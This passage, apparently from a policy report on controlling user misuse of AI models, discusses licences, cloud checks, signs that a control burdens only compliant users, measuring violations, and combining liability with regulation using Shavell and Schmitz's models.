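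After a model is released, a licence can restrain a firm that reads it and worries about breaking it. Cloud providers could add a further check when someone runs the model on their hardware. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) discusses identity checks and automated misuse monitoring at cloud providers in general, and notes that critics consider identity checks incompatible with privacy rules. Heavy computing use could also be a warning sign, but it may look the same as ordinary work. None of these checks covers someone who runs the model on their own computer.

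As with a block, the developer should count only the harm that withholding the model would prevent. Withholding therefore matters most when the model would be the most capable open one available.

### Signs that a control burdens only compliant users

A control can look active in the developer's records while mainly inconveniencing people who would have followed the rule anyway. None of the following signs proves this on its own, but each is a reason to investigate.

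| Sign | Data that would show it |
|---|---|
| Violations don't fall while complaints and exits rise | Violations in a random sample of traffic, with complaints and cancellations per 1,000 legitimate accounts, before and after |
| Most blocked requests are harmless | Expert review of a random sample of blocked requests |
| Banned users soon return | Time from each ban to the next account linked to the same person |
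| Replacement accounts stay cheap | Resellers' advertised prices before and after the change |
| Verified users break the rule as often as unverified ones | Violation rates in both groups for similar work |
| Human reviewers approve everything | The share of drafts they change and of planted errors they catch |
| Misuse moves to an older model | Attempts on both models, compared with a type of misuse that the control doesn't affect |

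Complaints mean little without figures on violations, because even an effective block annoys people and a clause that nobody reads produces no complaints.

The developer also has to measure violations independently of the control. Suppose it confirms 80 violations in the month before a change and 60 in the month after. It also runs test accounts that imitate violators, and its investigators catch 80% of these before the change but only 50% afterwards, perhaps because new identity checks take up their time. Dividing confirmed violations by these catch rates puts the true number at about 100 before the change and about 120 after, so violations rose even though confirmed cases fell by 25%. This correction works only if the test accounts behave like real violators, which is hard to ensure when the most skilled violators have never been caught.

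### Combining controls

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) gives a reason to use two imperfect controls together. A regulator doesn't know how dangerous each firm is, so a single safety standard will be too strict for some firms and too lax for others. Liability lets firms act on what they know about their own risks, but it fails when a firm might escape a lawsuit or couldn't pay the damages.

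*On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Schmitz, 2000) shows that combining these two controls can help when some firms can pay damages and others can't. But if all firms have the same wealth, and courts raise damages to make up for violators who escape liability, using both is never better than using the right one alone.

An illustrative version of the model shows why. Suppose the harm each user could cause is spread evenly between $0 and $1 million, and only the user knows the amount. Preventing the harm with probability x costs a user $500,000 × x². Half of the users could pay for any harm they cause, and the other half have no assets.

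| Control | Required x | Average cost of harm and prevention per user |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | None | $417,000 |
| One standard for everyone | 0.50 | $375,000 |
| Both | 0.41 | $362,000 |

The standard makes users without money take some care, and liability makes the most dangerous wealthy users take more care than the standard requires. The best standard is less strict when liability applies, a result Schmitz proves more generally. By the same reasoning, a developer whose customers are mostly firms with something to lose should block less than one that serves mostly anonymous users. But the model assumes that liability works well on users who can pay. AI developers have hardly ever sued over their usage policies, so they need to rely on blocking more than the model implies.

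Schmitz adds that if the standard could depend on wealth, it would be best to apply it only to poor users and rely on liability alone for rich ones, though this might violate equal treatment under the law. Verified access comes close to this when it lifts a block for organisations that can be held to their promises. Freelancers who can't qualify have a similar complaint about unequal treatment.

A second control reduces misuse only if it stops people the first one misses. In the worked comparison, suppose detection catches 40% of the misuse that gets past verified access. The two controls together then cost 0.15H + 1.5, which is less than verified access alone when H is above 2, and less than blocking for everyone at any H. But if detection catches only people who would have failed the identity check, it adds $200,000 to the cost without preventing any more misuse.

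Two controls are most likely to duplicate each other when they use the same evidence. A second classifier trained on the same examples will tend to miss the same requests, and a payment check may accept the same stolen identity that passed the passport check. The developer can test for this by running the second control for a month without letting it block anyone. If it flags 100 confirmed violators and the first control had already stopped 95 of them, the added benefit of the second is stopping the other five.

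A developer can also drop a control when a new one serves most of the same purpose, as OpenAI did when it replaced registration with monitoring in 2022. OpenAI still requires advance approval in some cases, such as for access intermediaries, where it may have trouble identifying the final user.
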